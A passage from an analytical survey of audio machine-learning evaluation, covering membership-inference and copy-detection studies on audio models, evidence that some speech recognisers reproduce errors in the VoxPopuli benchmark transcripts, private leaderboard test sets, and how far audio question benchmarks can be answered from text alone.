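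On SPGISpeech and Clotho, no baseline scores above 0.52, so the splits seem well matched. The attack's AUC falls to between 0.489 and 0.524 on these datasets. With 1,000 clips on each side, chance alone can move an AUC near 0.5 up or down by about 0.025, so these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. Dong and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the models protect individual recordings well.

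That seems fair about widespread storage, but the model could still have stored a few clips even with an AUC this close to 0.5. Some of the test clips may also have been in the original training data of Whisper, the source of Audio Flamingo 3's encoder. That would make members and non-members look more alike than they should.

### Does the model store a voice with its words?

Dong and colleagues then repeated the attack with altered audio on the four datasets they considered relatively clean. They replaced each clip with silence, random noise, or a synthetic version made from its text. For speech, a synthesiser read the same words in a different voice. For Clotho, a sound generator worked from the caption. NSynth has no synthetic version because its labels are too short. Each table cell gives the AUC for Audio Flamingo 3, then Music Flamingo.

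| Dataset | Original | Silence | Noise | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 / 0.681 | 0.521 / 0.516 | 0.539 / 0.516 | 0.484 / 0.498 |
| NSynth | 0.623 / 0.621 | 0.500 / 0.481 | 0.488 / 0.490 | none |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 / 0.507 | 0.494 / 0.503 | 0.503 / 0.512 | 0.498 / 0.494 |
| Clotho | 0.524 / 0.489 | 0.512 / 0.492 | 0.492 / 0.517 | 0.479 / 0.500 |

From these results they conclude that the models store the pairing of a particular voice with what it said, rather than words or voices alone. If so, a model could reveal that a certain person had made a certain statement, which would be a serious privacy problem.

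The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because silence, noise and a new synthetic voice remove the original microphone and room as well as the original speaker. If the attack worked by detecting a difference in recording conditions between the two splits, it would fall to chance in the same way.

VoxPopuli and NSynth, the only two of the four datasets where the attack initially found a substantial signal, aren't very clean either. The paper's criterion for a clean dataset is a blind AUC of about 0.5, which only SPGISpeech and Clotho meet. The acoustic baseline reaches 0.667 on VoxPopuli, between the attack's scores on the two models, and 0.627 on NSynth, slightly above both.

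NSynth consists of single instrument notes and contains no speech, yet its score collapses much as VoxPopuli's does. A collapse therefore can't be a distinctive sign that a model has linked a speaker's voice to their words.

Dong and colleagues do have some support from VoxPopuli, where the attack's scores barely correlate with the acoustic baseline's (r = 0.07 and 0.08). Two unrelated weak predictors of membership would produce about the same correlation, so the attack is probably using something other than those acoustic features. That could be a stored pairing or another difference between the splits, such as their speakers or topics.

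A better test would clone the voice of a speaker from the training data and have it say new words. Researchers would compare these clips with the same cloned voice saying the original words, and with other voices saying the original words, all made by the same synthesiser. None of the existing conditions pairs a known voice with new words, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

### Why shortcuts survive a chance result

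Even a flawless membership test would not detect shortcuts. Suppose a model answers "dog" with a probability of 0.95 whenever it detects traffic. If the training and test clips come from the same collection, they contain the same mix of traffic and dogs, so the model is equally confident on both sets and the test's AUC is 0.5. The test is valid only if the two sets are closely matched, but closer matching makes the shortcut harder to see. The test also misses a model that answers from the wording of the question, because the wording helps equally on training and test clips.

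The test can also miss storage when the sounds are synthetic and repetitive. In the beep example, every "new" test clip is identical to a training clip, so no method can tell them apart. Even the lookup table, which only stores recordings, would get an AUC of 0.5. A chance result is therefore evidence against instance memorisation as the main explanation of a high score only when the recordings are varied.

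### Weak signals in sound generators

Membership tests on sound generators give similar results. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tried several attacks on each of four models. For AudioGen, AudioLDM2 and FIGARO (which writes MIDI rather than sound), the AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.56. TANGO, trained on only about 46,000 clips, reached 0.705. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the best attack on TANGO correctly identified almost 17% of members.

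Weak evidence from single clips can add up. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, with means d standard deviations apart. An auditor who compares n suspect clips with n clips known to be new has an even chance of finding a difference at the 1% significance level when

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.33}{d}\right)^2$$

An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a d of 0.74 and requires about 20 clips, while an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a d of 0.18 and requires about 340. Proboszcz and colleagues needed 20 clips for TANGO, 300 each for AudioLDM2 and FIGARO, and 900 for AudioGen. The formula fits only some of these numbers, partly because the researchers combined several measures. But it explains why training can leave a detectable trace even when no single clip gives a clear result. Pooling also magnifies any mismatch between the two sets of clips, so well-matched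 splits matter even more than in the single-clip test.

Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, did no better than chance at identifying the training examples of MuseGAN, an older generator of musical notes. They then tested a deliberately overfitted version, which they expected to be an easier target, and had a success rate of 11%. That is roughly what guessing would achieve, because only 10% of the candidates in that test were training examples, though they considered it worse than the first result.

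In *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results, with accuracy of up to 98.6% across three generators. This includes 97.5% on AudioLDM2, where Proboszcz and colleagues had found almost nothing. They use the target model to generate music from a description of a candidate track. A classifier then compares the track with the generated music and predicts whether the track was in the training data.

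The way Liu and colleagues chose their tracks weakens the test. The members were existing tracks from music datasets, while a generator called Jam made all the non-members from descriptions of the members. This keeps genre and instruments similar, but a classifier can succeed by telling existing music from Jam's output. The Deezer experiments showed that a small network can easily detect the marks of a decoder. Liu and colleagues got their best results with features from an audio codec, which is consistent with the classifier detecting such marks, and ten training pairs were enough for 96.6% accuracy on AudioLDM2.

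They acknowledge that part of the signal may depend on how they built the non-members. They could easily have checked this with a blind baseline, which gives the classifier the candidate track without the target model's output. They don't report one, so the 98.6% is poor evidence that the model has stored recordings.

### Searching the output for copies

Researchers can also test sound generators more directly, by comparing their output with the training recordings. There are too many pairs to check by ear, so software reduces each clip to a list of numbers, finds the closest training clip for each generated one, and passes the best matches to human listeners.

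*Generation or Replication* (Bralios, Wichern and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of matching similar sounds in tests of TANGO. One used a coarse spectrogram, which matches sounds with similar energy at similar times and pitches. The other used CLAP, a network trained to match sounds with captions, which tends to match sounds with similar meanings. Some sounds resemble almost everything, so the researchers lowered each clip's similarity scores according to how closely it resembled a separate background collection.

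Bralios and colleagues also trained TANGO on smaller sets and prompted each version with its own training captions. With 1,000 training clips, over 90% of the outputs were almost identical to training recordings. With 5,000, listeners confirmed 31 copies among the 178 best spectrogram matches and 28 among the 178 best CLAP matches, with only two copies on both lists. With the full set of about 45,000, each method found around a dozen possible copies. They estimated the rate at roughly 5 to 10 per 10,000 clips.

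The small overlap at 5,000 clips suggests that each method misses many copies, so these counts are minimums. The effect of dataset size also can't be separated from the effect of repetition, because the versions trained on fewer clips ran for as many steps as the full model. Each clip in the set of 1,000 therefore came up about 45 times as often as in the full set.

### A match at 1,000 hertz

In *Stable Audio Open*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024) searched their generator's output for copies of its 486,492 training recordings. They generated audio from two sets of prompts, one from recordings that occurred more than once in the training set and the other 11,000 random training prompts. For each set, they used CLAP to find the 50 outputs closest to the training data and listened to them. They found no copies. The closest matches included well-defined sounds such as "storm" and "1000Hz".

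A match on "1000Hz" is very weak evidence of copying, because a steady pure tone is defined by only its length, frequency, volume and phase (where in its cycle the wave begins).

$$x(t) = A\sin(2\pi \cdot 1000\,t + \varphi)$$

The prompt fixes the frequency, and on its own the phase makes no audible difference. Any generator that follows the prompt correctly will produce something very close to every other recording of a 1,000 Hz tone. The value of a match as evidence depends on how much likelier it is with copying than without:

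$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not copied})}$$

For the tone, these probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.95, a ratio of 1.04, so a match should barely change anyone's view of whether the model stored the recording. For a clip with three barks at particular moments and a lorry passing after the second, the first probability might still be 0.99, but an independent attempt might match the clip this closely only once in 10,000 tries. The ratio would then be about 9,900.

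Bralios and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a match as a copy only if it reproduces a complex pattern over time and pitch, which excludes constant tones and steady noise. For written music, *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) compares a generated melody with its closest and second-closest training melodies. Copying is more likely when the first is very close and the second is much further away. A generated tone would usually not be flagged as a copy, because it would be about equally close to every similar tone in the training set. For the same reason, the test would usually miss a true copy of a recording that appears twice in the training data.

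A model may still have stored a particular recording of a tone. Its output would show this only if it included an accidental detail of that one recording, such as a click 3.2 seconds in.

### Better detectors and more specific prompts

In *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*, Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025) tried to stop Stable Audio Open from copying its training clips without retraining it. The model starts from noise and removes it in 100 steps. Meanwhile, their software estimates the finished sound and uses CLAP to find the nearest training clip. If the two are too similar, the software weakens the prompt's influence, steers away from the clip's caption, and pushes the sound itself away from the clip.

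On 60 prompts chosen as likely to trigger copying, average CLAP similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.40. But the method uses CLAP to steer generation, so a lower CLAP score is close to guaranteed. With MERT, a separate network trained on music, similarity fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. The match between sound and prompt also dropped, from 0.32 to 0.14, so some of the improvement may come from generating a different kind of sound from the one requested.

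Messina and colleagues show one output that follows a training recording almost moment by moment when the guidance is off, which makes the negative result of Evans and colleagues less reassuring. But Messina and colleagues mostly measure similarity rather than having listeners confirm copies.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, did use listeners, and their results cast doubt on CLAP as a detector. They audited their own generator, MixAudio. It produces single instrument parts from a short sample of an instrument and, optionally, a recording of the rest of the track. Four search methods flagged 171 of 994 generated parts, and three of the authors listened to each one beside its closest training recording. They did not count commonplace matches, such as a shared stock chord progression.

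The listeners confirmed 32 matches. CLAP had flagged one of them, while musicDNA, the team's own model for recognising different versions of a piece, had flagged 29. However, about half of musicDNA's flags were false alarms, and the count excludes any copies that all four methods missed. Results for sound effects may also differ from those for instrument parts. Even so, a search that uses CLAP to choose which clips listeners check could miss a lot of copied music.

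Only one of the 32 is a clear case of copying from training. In the other 31, the training set contained a second copy of the recording that had supplied the sample, so the generator may have been following its input. The generator reproduced the clear case with all eight random seeds that Kim and colleagues tried, but with none of eight after they removed the recording of the rest of the track.

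Exact lyrics can have a similar effect. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes earlier work in which YuE, an open song generator, replicated songs when given their exact lyrics. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that filters that block known lyrics don't fully solve this, because substitute words that sound alike can also lead a model to reproduce the song. They also describe a judgment of 31 July 2026, not yet final, in which the Munich Regional Court found that two versions of the commercial song generator Suno infringed copyright in six compositions, partly through memorisation. Prompting a model only with loose descriptions could easily miss songs that it reproduces from their lyrics.

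## Speech recognisers that reproduce the benchmark's transcript

Researchers can compare a speech recogniser's output word for word with the official transcript in a public dataset. This comparison can reveal more than membership inference when the transcript contains a mistake. In one recording from the European Parliament, the speaker mentions "more than one thousand six hundred amendments", but the transcript has "more than 1 amendments". A recogniser that also writes "more than 1 amendments" probably didn't get the error from the audio.

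*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) builds three tests around cases like this and runs them on 11 open automatic speech recognition (ASR) models. The whole team works at Hume AI, which develops voice AI. The worked examples come from a companion article, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird. Bezzam works at Hugging Face, which runs the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers.

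The leaderboard ranks models by word error rate. If a recogniser's output has S wrong words, D missing words and I extra words compared with an official transcript of N words, the rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In another clip from the same collection, VoxPopuli, the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the 16-word transcript leaves out "Thank you". A recogniser that gets every spoken word right therefore has an error rate of 12.5% because of the two extra words, while one that leaves out "Thank you" gets a perfect score. Six of the 11 models left it out.

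### Copying mistakes in the transcript

To find more mistakes like these, Lebryk and colleagues ran four accurate recognisers on VoxPopuli's test clips and flagged every place where all four agreed on a correction to the transcript. They found 1,113 mistakes in 745 clips, or 40% of the test set. In 586 cases the transcript had a wrong word, in 441 it left a word out, and in 86 it had an extra one. Human annotators had independently corrected some of the same transcripts, and their corrections included 93% of the flagged mistakes.

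A model fitted to the benchmark will often copy mistakes in the benchmark's transcript, which a model that transcribes only what is in the audio should almost never do. The table shows the percentage of mistakes that each model copied, first for those the panel of recognisers flagged and then for those the human annotators marked. The last column is for parliamentary recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended.

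| Model | VoxPopuli, panel | VoxPopuli, human annotators | New recordings, panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30 | 52 | 12 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 41 | 15 |
| Granite-Speech | 21 | 42 | 12 |
| Higgs-Audio | 21 | 39 | 17 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19 | 38 | 19 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 38 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Moonshine | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Voxtral | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 7 | 14 |
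| Whisper | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The first six models also have the six lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. The other five have rates of 6.5% or more. Cohere-Transcribe copied the most mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*, Cohere claimed first place for it on the whole leaderboard, with an average error rate of 5.42%.

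Copying could account for much of the difference between the two groups. Roughly 3% of the words in the transcripts are flagged as mistakes, so even a flawless recogniser would have an error rate of about 3%. A model that copies 30% of the mistakes instead of 2% would lower its error rate by about 0.8 percentage points, and the gap between the groups is 0.7 points.

Human annotations rank the models in almost the same order as the panel of models does, which mostly removes the worry that the panel favours models like its own members. Those members, Qwen3-ASR, Moonshine, Voxtral and Kimi-Audio, all have low rates, although the researchers scored each one only on mistakes that the other three had flagged. Whisper, which wasn't on the panel, also has a low rate on both measures. Most rates roughly double on the human-marked mistakes, perhaps because the panel had to be unanimous, which excluded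 less clear-cut cases.

On the new recordings, five of the first six models copied fewer mistakes, but Phi-4 didn't change and four of the other five copied more. The new speeches contain different sentences, and some of their flagged mistakes may be harder to judge, so it seems safer to compare the two groups than to follow a single model across the columns. The first six models copied an average of 17 percentage points more mistakes than the other five on VoxPopuli, but only 4 points more on the new recordings.

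### Silenced numbers

The second test works even when the transcript has no mistakes. The researchers picked a number that the speaker says, silenced every mention of it in the clip along with 120 milliseconds on either side, and checked whether the model still wrote it. They chose numbers because a model can rarely infer them from the rest of the sentence. A model that transcribes only the audio should leave the number out or get it wrong. In a clip about "the 2011 draft budget", one of the 11 models still wrote the year.

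On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, some of the models with the best benchmark scores recovered 30–40% of the silenced numbers. Recovery rates were lower on parliamentary speech, where Cohere-Transcribe recovered 19% of the numbers on VoxPopuli and 7% on the new recordings. The other models recovered at most about 8% on either set. Whisper, which copied the fewest flagged mistakes, had the highest rate among them. Canary-Qwen recovered slightly more on the new recordings than on VoxPopuli.

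Some of these recoveries must be good guesses. A model that is given the words "draft budget" in a parliamentary speech can narrow down the year considerably. To separate guessing from other sources of information, Lebryk and colleagues computed audio lift. They measured the probability that a model gives to the silenced number, r, when it receives the rest of the clip, x, and again when the entire clip is silent, x_∅. The model has the surrounding transcript both times.

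$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x_{\varnothing})}{\text{number of characters in } r}$$

If the probability of "2011" is 0.01 when the whole clip is silent and 0.2 when only the gap is, the lift is log(20)/4, or about 0.75. The audible words after the gap may help the model guess, so a positive lift isn't suspicious in itself. The researchers therefore had a speech synthesiser read the same 115 sentences in different voices. The later words help equally in every voice, so they can't explain a difference in lift between voices.

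| Model | Real recording | Clone of a VoxPopuli test speaker | Clone of a new parliamentary speaker | Generic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Canary-Qwen | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Higgs-Audio | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Whisper | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

For the first four models, a missing number is easier to predict when the rest of the sentence is in a voice from the benchmark. Whisper's lift goes up with the generic voice, so synthetic speech doesn't lower every model's lift. Lebryk and colleagues describe the four models' lift as collapsing towards zero with the generic voice, which fits Higgs-Audio, but Canary-Qwen keeps more than half of its lift. Ordinary inference from the later words could account for the remaining lift.

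### Two spellings that sound the same

The third test uses words whose spelling can't be determined from the audio. VoxPopuli's transcripts always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's have "Mister". Within LibriSpeech, some transcripts have the old-fashioned "any one" and others "anyone". A model that transcribes only the audio should use one spelling throughout or vary in a way unrelated to the benchmark, while a model fitted to the benchmark switches spellings to match its transcripts.

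The researchers measured this with a switch rate, the lower of a model's two success rates. A model that always writes "Mister" matches every LibriSpeech transcript and no VoxPopuli transcript, so its switch rate is 0%. A model that chooses at random has a switch rate of at most 50%. A model that matches "Mr" in 95% of cases and "Mister" in 80% has a switch rate of 80%.

Six of the 11 models were significantly above 50% for "Mr" and "Mister", and some reached about 90%. For "any one" and "anyone", eight were above 50%. The second result is more surprising because knowing that a clip comes from LibriSpeech isn't enough to choose the right spelling. Six models used two words, as the transcript does, in a sentence that ends "we should not shoot any one", but only two models used two words in a sentence about what "the captain or anyone else" understood.

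But a sentence's wording may well hint at its age, and older books are more likely to contain "any one". A good human transcriber who recognised an old adventure story might choose the old spelling too. The leaderboard's software also evens out some spelling differences before scoring, so a matching spelling doesn't always improve a model's rank. This test shows that many models adapt to a clip's source, which is a much weaker finding than models copying a mistake or supplying a number that was silenced in the audio.

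### The cues that set off the copying

The six models that dropped "Thank you" from the parliamentary clip can transcribe the phrase. All 11 models included it when a generic synthetic voice said the same sentence. With a clone of the original speaker's voice, five of the six still omitted it. With a clone of someone who spoke in the parliament in 2026, only Phi-4 omitted it.

For all the flagged mistakes, Lebryk and colleagues tested the models on cloned voices of VoxPopuli test speakers other than the original speaker. The models behaved roughly the same way as they did on the real recordings, so they can't have been responding only to a stored copy of the original waveform. Many of the models copied the benchmark's transcript much less when generic voices read the same words.

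Changing audio unrelated to the disputed word also had large effects. When the researchers cut each clip to a short window around the mistake, the six models' copying rates fell from 18–30% to 8–13%. When they instead kept the whole clip and added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end, the rates of five models fell to 3–6%, but Granite-Speech's hardly changed, from 21% to 20%. Adding more VoxPopuli speech to the end did not change the copying rates on real clips, but it raised those of five models by 4 to 10 percentage points on clips that used clones of the new parliamentary speakers.

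This is a clear failure of robust perception, because unrelated conversation at the end of a clip shouldn't affect how the model transcribes the opening words. It also suggests that much of the information about those words was present in the model all along.

The researchers looked for that information in the encoders. They compared two versions of each clip, one with VoxPopuli speech added and one with audiobook speech added, and calculated the average difference between an encoder's vectors for the two. Subtracting this difference from the vectors during transcription reduced copying from 30% to 4% in Cohere-Transcribe, from 23% to 2% in Canary-Qwen and from 18% to 1% in Parakeet. The models' word error rates rose against the official transcripts but fell by 25–40% against the corrected ones. Removing a random direction had no such effect.

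The method failed on Phi-4, whose rate stayed at 20%, although adding conversation to its clips had worked well. Phi-4's copying probably arises in the part of the model that produces text. When asked to translate the speech into Spanish instead of transcribing it, Phi-4 included the thanks in 61% of a small set of clips where its transcriptions had always left them out.

### Guesswork, house style or the test set

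A language prior, the tendency to write whatever words are likely in context, can explain some of the recovered numbers, but not why the same sentence leads to less copying in a generic voice, since the words are equally likely whoever says them. It also doesn't fit the output of four models that wrote the ungrammatical "more than 1 amendments" or "more than one amendments". Lebryk and colleagues looked separately at the 62 of 92 silenced VoxPopuli numbers that were hardest to predict from the text. If the models were only guessing, they should have done worse on these, but Cohere-Transcribe's recovery rate rose from 27% to 36% and Canary-Qwen's from 14% to 24%.

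House style is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Parliamentary transcripts often leave out courtesies, and a model trained on VoxPopuli's training clips could learn to do the same without training on the test clips. It could also learn when to write "Mr" or "Mister". Even "more than 1 amendments" might come from a regular fault in transcript preparation, which a model could have learned as a rule. The models that copy most also seem to have trained on less data, mostly under a million hours compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR, so the conventions of any one dataset may have influenced them more.

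However, a general parliamentary style should carry over to new parliamentary speech, and the transcripts of the 2026 recordings also leave out courtesies. Phi-4 behaves much as this explanation predicts. The other five models' lower rates on new speech suggest a narrower cue in VoxPopuli's own recordings. This doesn't necessarily mean the models memorised particular speeches. Microphones and file compression may have changed since VoxPopuli's speeches were recorded, and a model could associate the older sound with the older transcripts. A good control would be parliamentary speeches from the same years that never went into VoxPopuli, but the researchers didn't test any.

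This leaves the possibility that developers trained on the test set itself. The silenced numbers are the best evidence for it, since a model couldn't recover a particular missing number from house style alone, but the evidence is fairly weak outside Cohere-Transcribe and Canary-Qwen. If only the test transcripts had leaked into a model's text backbone, a generic voice reading the same words should also trigger the copying. Cohere-Transcribe and Parakeet also use an older design that isn't built around a large language model, so a leak through the text backbone is an unlikely explanation for them.

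Lebryk and colleagues leave the cause open. The three tests don't rule out training on the test recordings and transcripts together. In the public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, but this overlap doesn't explain the results, because the high-copying models copied 22% of the mistakes for overlapping speakers and 26% for the others. Developers could also produce the effect by training many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best benchmark score.

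*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same company, reported a preliminary version of the experiments in July. It was less cautious, taking the copied mistakes and silenced numbers as evidence of memorised audio. Its main purpose was to introduce Hume's own voice benchmark, and it used these results to argue that the field needs tests with withheld data. Hume therefore has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. However, none of the 11 models is Hume's, and the company has published its code, so the models' developers could check the results on VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech themselves. None of the developers appears to have replied publicly.

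### Private test sets on the leaderboard

Hugging Face had begun to address the problem before the study came out. In May 2026 it added recordings that model developers can't download, as *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains. ("Benchmaxxing" is slang for tuning a model to a benchmark.) Two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied 11 sets totalling about 30 hours of English. Roughly ten hours are read from a script and the rest is spontaneous conversation. The speakers have American, British, Canadian, Australian or Indian accents. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced the addition of Egyptian and Nigerian accents.

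Developers submit a model, and Hugging Face runs it on the private recordings. Hugging Face publishes average scores for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, but no score for any single set, so that developers can't tune a model to one supplier or accent. The leaderboard's main average still uses only the public sets. Users can include the private sets, and a column then shows how many places each model gains or loses.

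The announcements from Hugging Face and Appen don't analyse how much the ranking changes. Appen (2026) warns that systems that excel on clean, American-accented audio may do worse on conversation or with non-native speakers, but it gives no error rates. Even a large increase in a model's error rate on the private sets wouldn't show that the model was fitted to the public ones, because conversation contains interruptions and hesitations that make it harder to transcribe than a speech or an audiobook. A drop in rank is somewhat better evidence, since every model is tested on the same harder recordings, but a model might also drop because its developers designed it for dictation.

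Private recordings may also resemble data a model has been trained on. Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, pointed out in a comment on the announcement that both suppliers also sell training data to developers of speech recognisers. Hugging Face has asked the suppliers not to sell these recordings, but it accepts that similar data from the same supplier could give a model an advantage. For that reason, it used two suppliers, gave them equal weight in the private average and left both out of the main average.

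Secrecy also makes the reference transcripts harder to check. Outsiders found the mistakes in VoxPopuli because anyone can compare its recordings with its transcripts. Hugging Face says it took extra care over the private transcripts. Other researchers also can't silence a number in the private recordings or add conversation to the end. A private set can show that a model does well on recordings its developers couldn't download, but investigating how the model arrived at its answers takes something like Hume's three tests. Hugging Face has since added two of them, the copied mistakes and the spelling switches, to the leaderboard under the heading "Benchmark fitting".

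Even on secret recordings, word error rate counts a wrong digit in a phone number the same as a missing "the". *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares Whisper with a newer version of Parakeet on 300 workplace recordings full of phone numbers, file paths and similar details. Both models had error rates near 10%, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87% of the exact values and Parakeet's preserved 79%.

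## Answering questions about a sound without hearing it

An audio-language model can answer many multiple-choice questions about a recording correctly without hearing it. For example, MMAU, a benchmark for these models, includes a question about the source of a "moo" sound, which a text-only model can answer with "cow". Foo and colleagues, who quote this question, measured how often the text alone is enough.

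### Removing the audio

They tested eight audio-language models on three benchmarks. They used a 1,000-question sample of MMAU, which covers speech, music and everyday sounds. MMAR also has 1,000 questions, some about mixtures of these three types of audio, and MMAU-Pro extends MMAU to 5,305 items. Each model answered the multiple-choice questions twice, once with the audio and once with only the text. The researchers also gave the questions to each model's text backbone before any audio training. They define the text-prior rate as a model's accuracy without audio divided by its accuracy with audio.

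$$R_{\text{TP}} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}}$$

The table gives averages for the eight models, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Chance | Text backbone | No audio | Full audio | Text-prior rate | Rate corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 45 |
| MMAR | 25.0 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 42 |

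Foo and colleagues conclude that models keep 60–72% of their scores without any audio. This is correct but easy to misread, because a model can get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing at random. A model that scores 25% without audio and 50% with it has a text-prior rate of 50%, even though the wording of the questions hasn't helped it. Subtracting chance from both scores corrects for this, and the last column of the table does so for the averages.

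$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{none}} - \text{chance}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{chance}}$$

After the correction, text alone accounts for less than half of what the models achieve above chance. MMAU-Pro no longer looks worse than MMAU, and MMAR looks considerably better than both. The differences between models also become much larger. On MMAU, the rate for DeSTA-2.5 falls from 43% to 8%, so the wording barely helps it, while the rate for Audio Flamingo 3 only falls from 81% to 72%.

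Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni share a text backbone, which scores 45.5% on MMAU. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni scores 48.7% and Audio Flamingo 3 scores 60.9%, so Audio Flamingo 3's audio training apparently made it much better at answering MMAU's questions without listening. On MMAR, though, its score without audio is slightly below the backbone's, so the improvement seems to be specific to MMAU and MMAU-Pro. Several people worked on both Audio Flamingo 3 and MMAU, so the training questions may be phrased like the test questions, or some test questions may have leaked into the training data. Foo and colleagues don't test either explanation.

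Within the benchmarks, the benefit of hearing the audio also varies widely by type of question. On MMAU's speech questions, the average score rises from 39.5% without audio to 67.2% with it. On the 1,047 questions about everyday sounds in MMAU-Pro, it rises only from 41.6% to 44.5%, so a high score on those questions would be very weak evidence of hearing. On MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions, the models scored slightly higher without the audio (67.9%) than with it (66.0%).

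The no-audio score shows how much of a benchmark a model could pass without the recording, but it does not prove that the model ignores the recording when it has one. The score is therefore a reason to doubt the benchmark more than the model.

### Silence and refusals

Researchers often test whether a model needs the recording by replacing it with silence. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) reports that models given silent audio correctly answered up to 49.8% of the questions in MMAU, 36.6% in MMAR and 37.8% in MMSU, a test of spoken language.

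Silence is a poor substitute for missing audio because the model still has to process it as a sound. If the question is how many dogs are barking, "none" is a sensible answer to a silent clip, but a model with no clip can only guess. Silence can also interfere with questions unrelated to sound. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) added irrelevant audio to three text-only benchmarks and found that it lowered accuracy and made the models' answers less stable. Silence destabilised answers as much as synthetic noise did, and longer clips did more harm. A test with silent clips may therefore understate how much a model can answer from text. Foo and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the audio.

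Leaving it out causes a different problem, because some models refuse to answer. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a benchmark of Spanish speech, tested text-only models on its questions. A small Qwen model scored 41.0%, well above the 23.05% expected from guessing. The larger of two Gemma 4 models scored only 23.8%, but it refused 53% of the questions, and each refusal counted as wrong. It was right on about half of the questions it answered. Those may have been the easiest to guess, but the overall score alone would suggest that the text did not help the model at all.

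Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are you really listening?*, also encountered refusals on a music benchmark, so they changed the prompt to require an answer ("You must guess one, even if you did not hear the audio"). Refusals may also have lowered some of the backbone scores reported by Foo and colleagues. For example, Voxtral's text backbone scored 20.0% on MMAU-Pro, almost six points below chance. A fair baseline should omit the audio, require a guess and report any refusals separately.

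### How much of the clip a model needs

Foo and colleagues also tested whether models need the whole recording. They cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the same question about each piece separately. Among the questions that a model got right with the full clip and wrong with no audio, they counted a question as needing the whole clip if no single piece led to the right answer. On average, only 3.0–4.2% of these questions needed the whole clip.

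This method makes it too easy for a fragment to pass. A model that guesses independently among four options for each of n pieces gets at least one right with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n$$

The chance of guessing correctly on at least one piece is 44% with two pieces, 76% with five, and 98% with all 14 pieces from the four ways of cutting the clip. If the researchers pooled all 14, guessing alone would leave only 1.8% of questions in the "whole clip" category, which is lower than the figure they report. They don't say which pieces they used for this count, and they don't correct for guessing.

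A real model that gets nothing useful from a fragment may repeat the wrong answer it gave without audio instead of guessing again, so lucky answers are probably less common than the formula implies. Even so, we can't conclude from the 3.0–4.2% figure that nearly all of these questions depend on a short part of the clip.

Average accuracy on the separate halves is better evidence, because one lucky answer doesn't count as a complete success. The table gives these averages for MMAU. Its last column shows how much of the improvement from adding audio remains when the model receives only half the clip.

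| Subject | No audio | Half clip | Full clip | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39.5 | 57.5 | 67.2 | 65% |
| Everyday sounds | 47.2 | 68.3 | 72.8 | 82% |
| Music | 47.1 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 93% |

Questions that need both halves of a clip add nothing to the improvement from a single half, so they can account for at most roughly 35% of the improvement for speech and 7% for music. The true figures may be much lower. If the decisive word in a speech clip occurs in the first half, the second half is useless on its own, and averaging the two halves keeps only half of the improvement even though one half was enough. The music questions, at least, seem to need very little of the clip.

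That isn't necessarily a fault. One bark is enough to identify a dog, and a model that recognises the dog from two seconds of audio has still perceived it. The result matters more for benchmarks meant to test whether a model can follow a long recording.

### The words and the tone of voice

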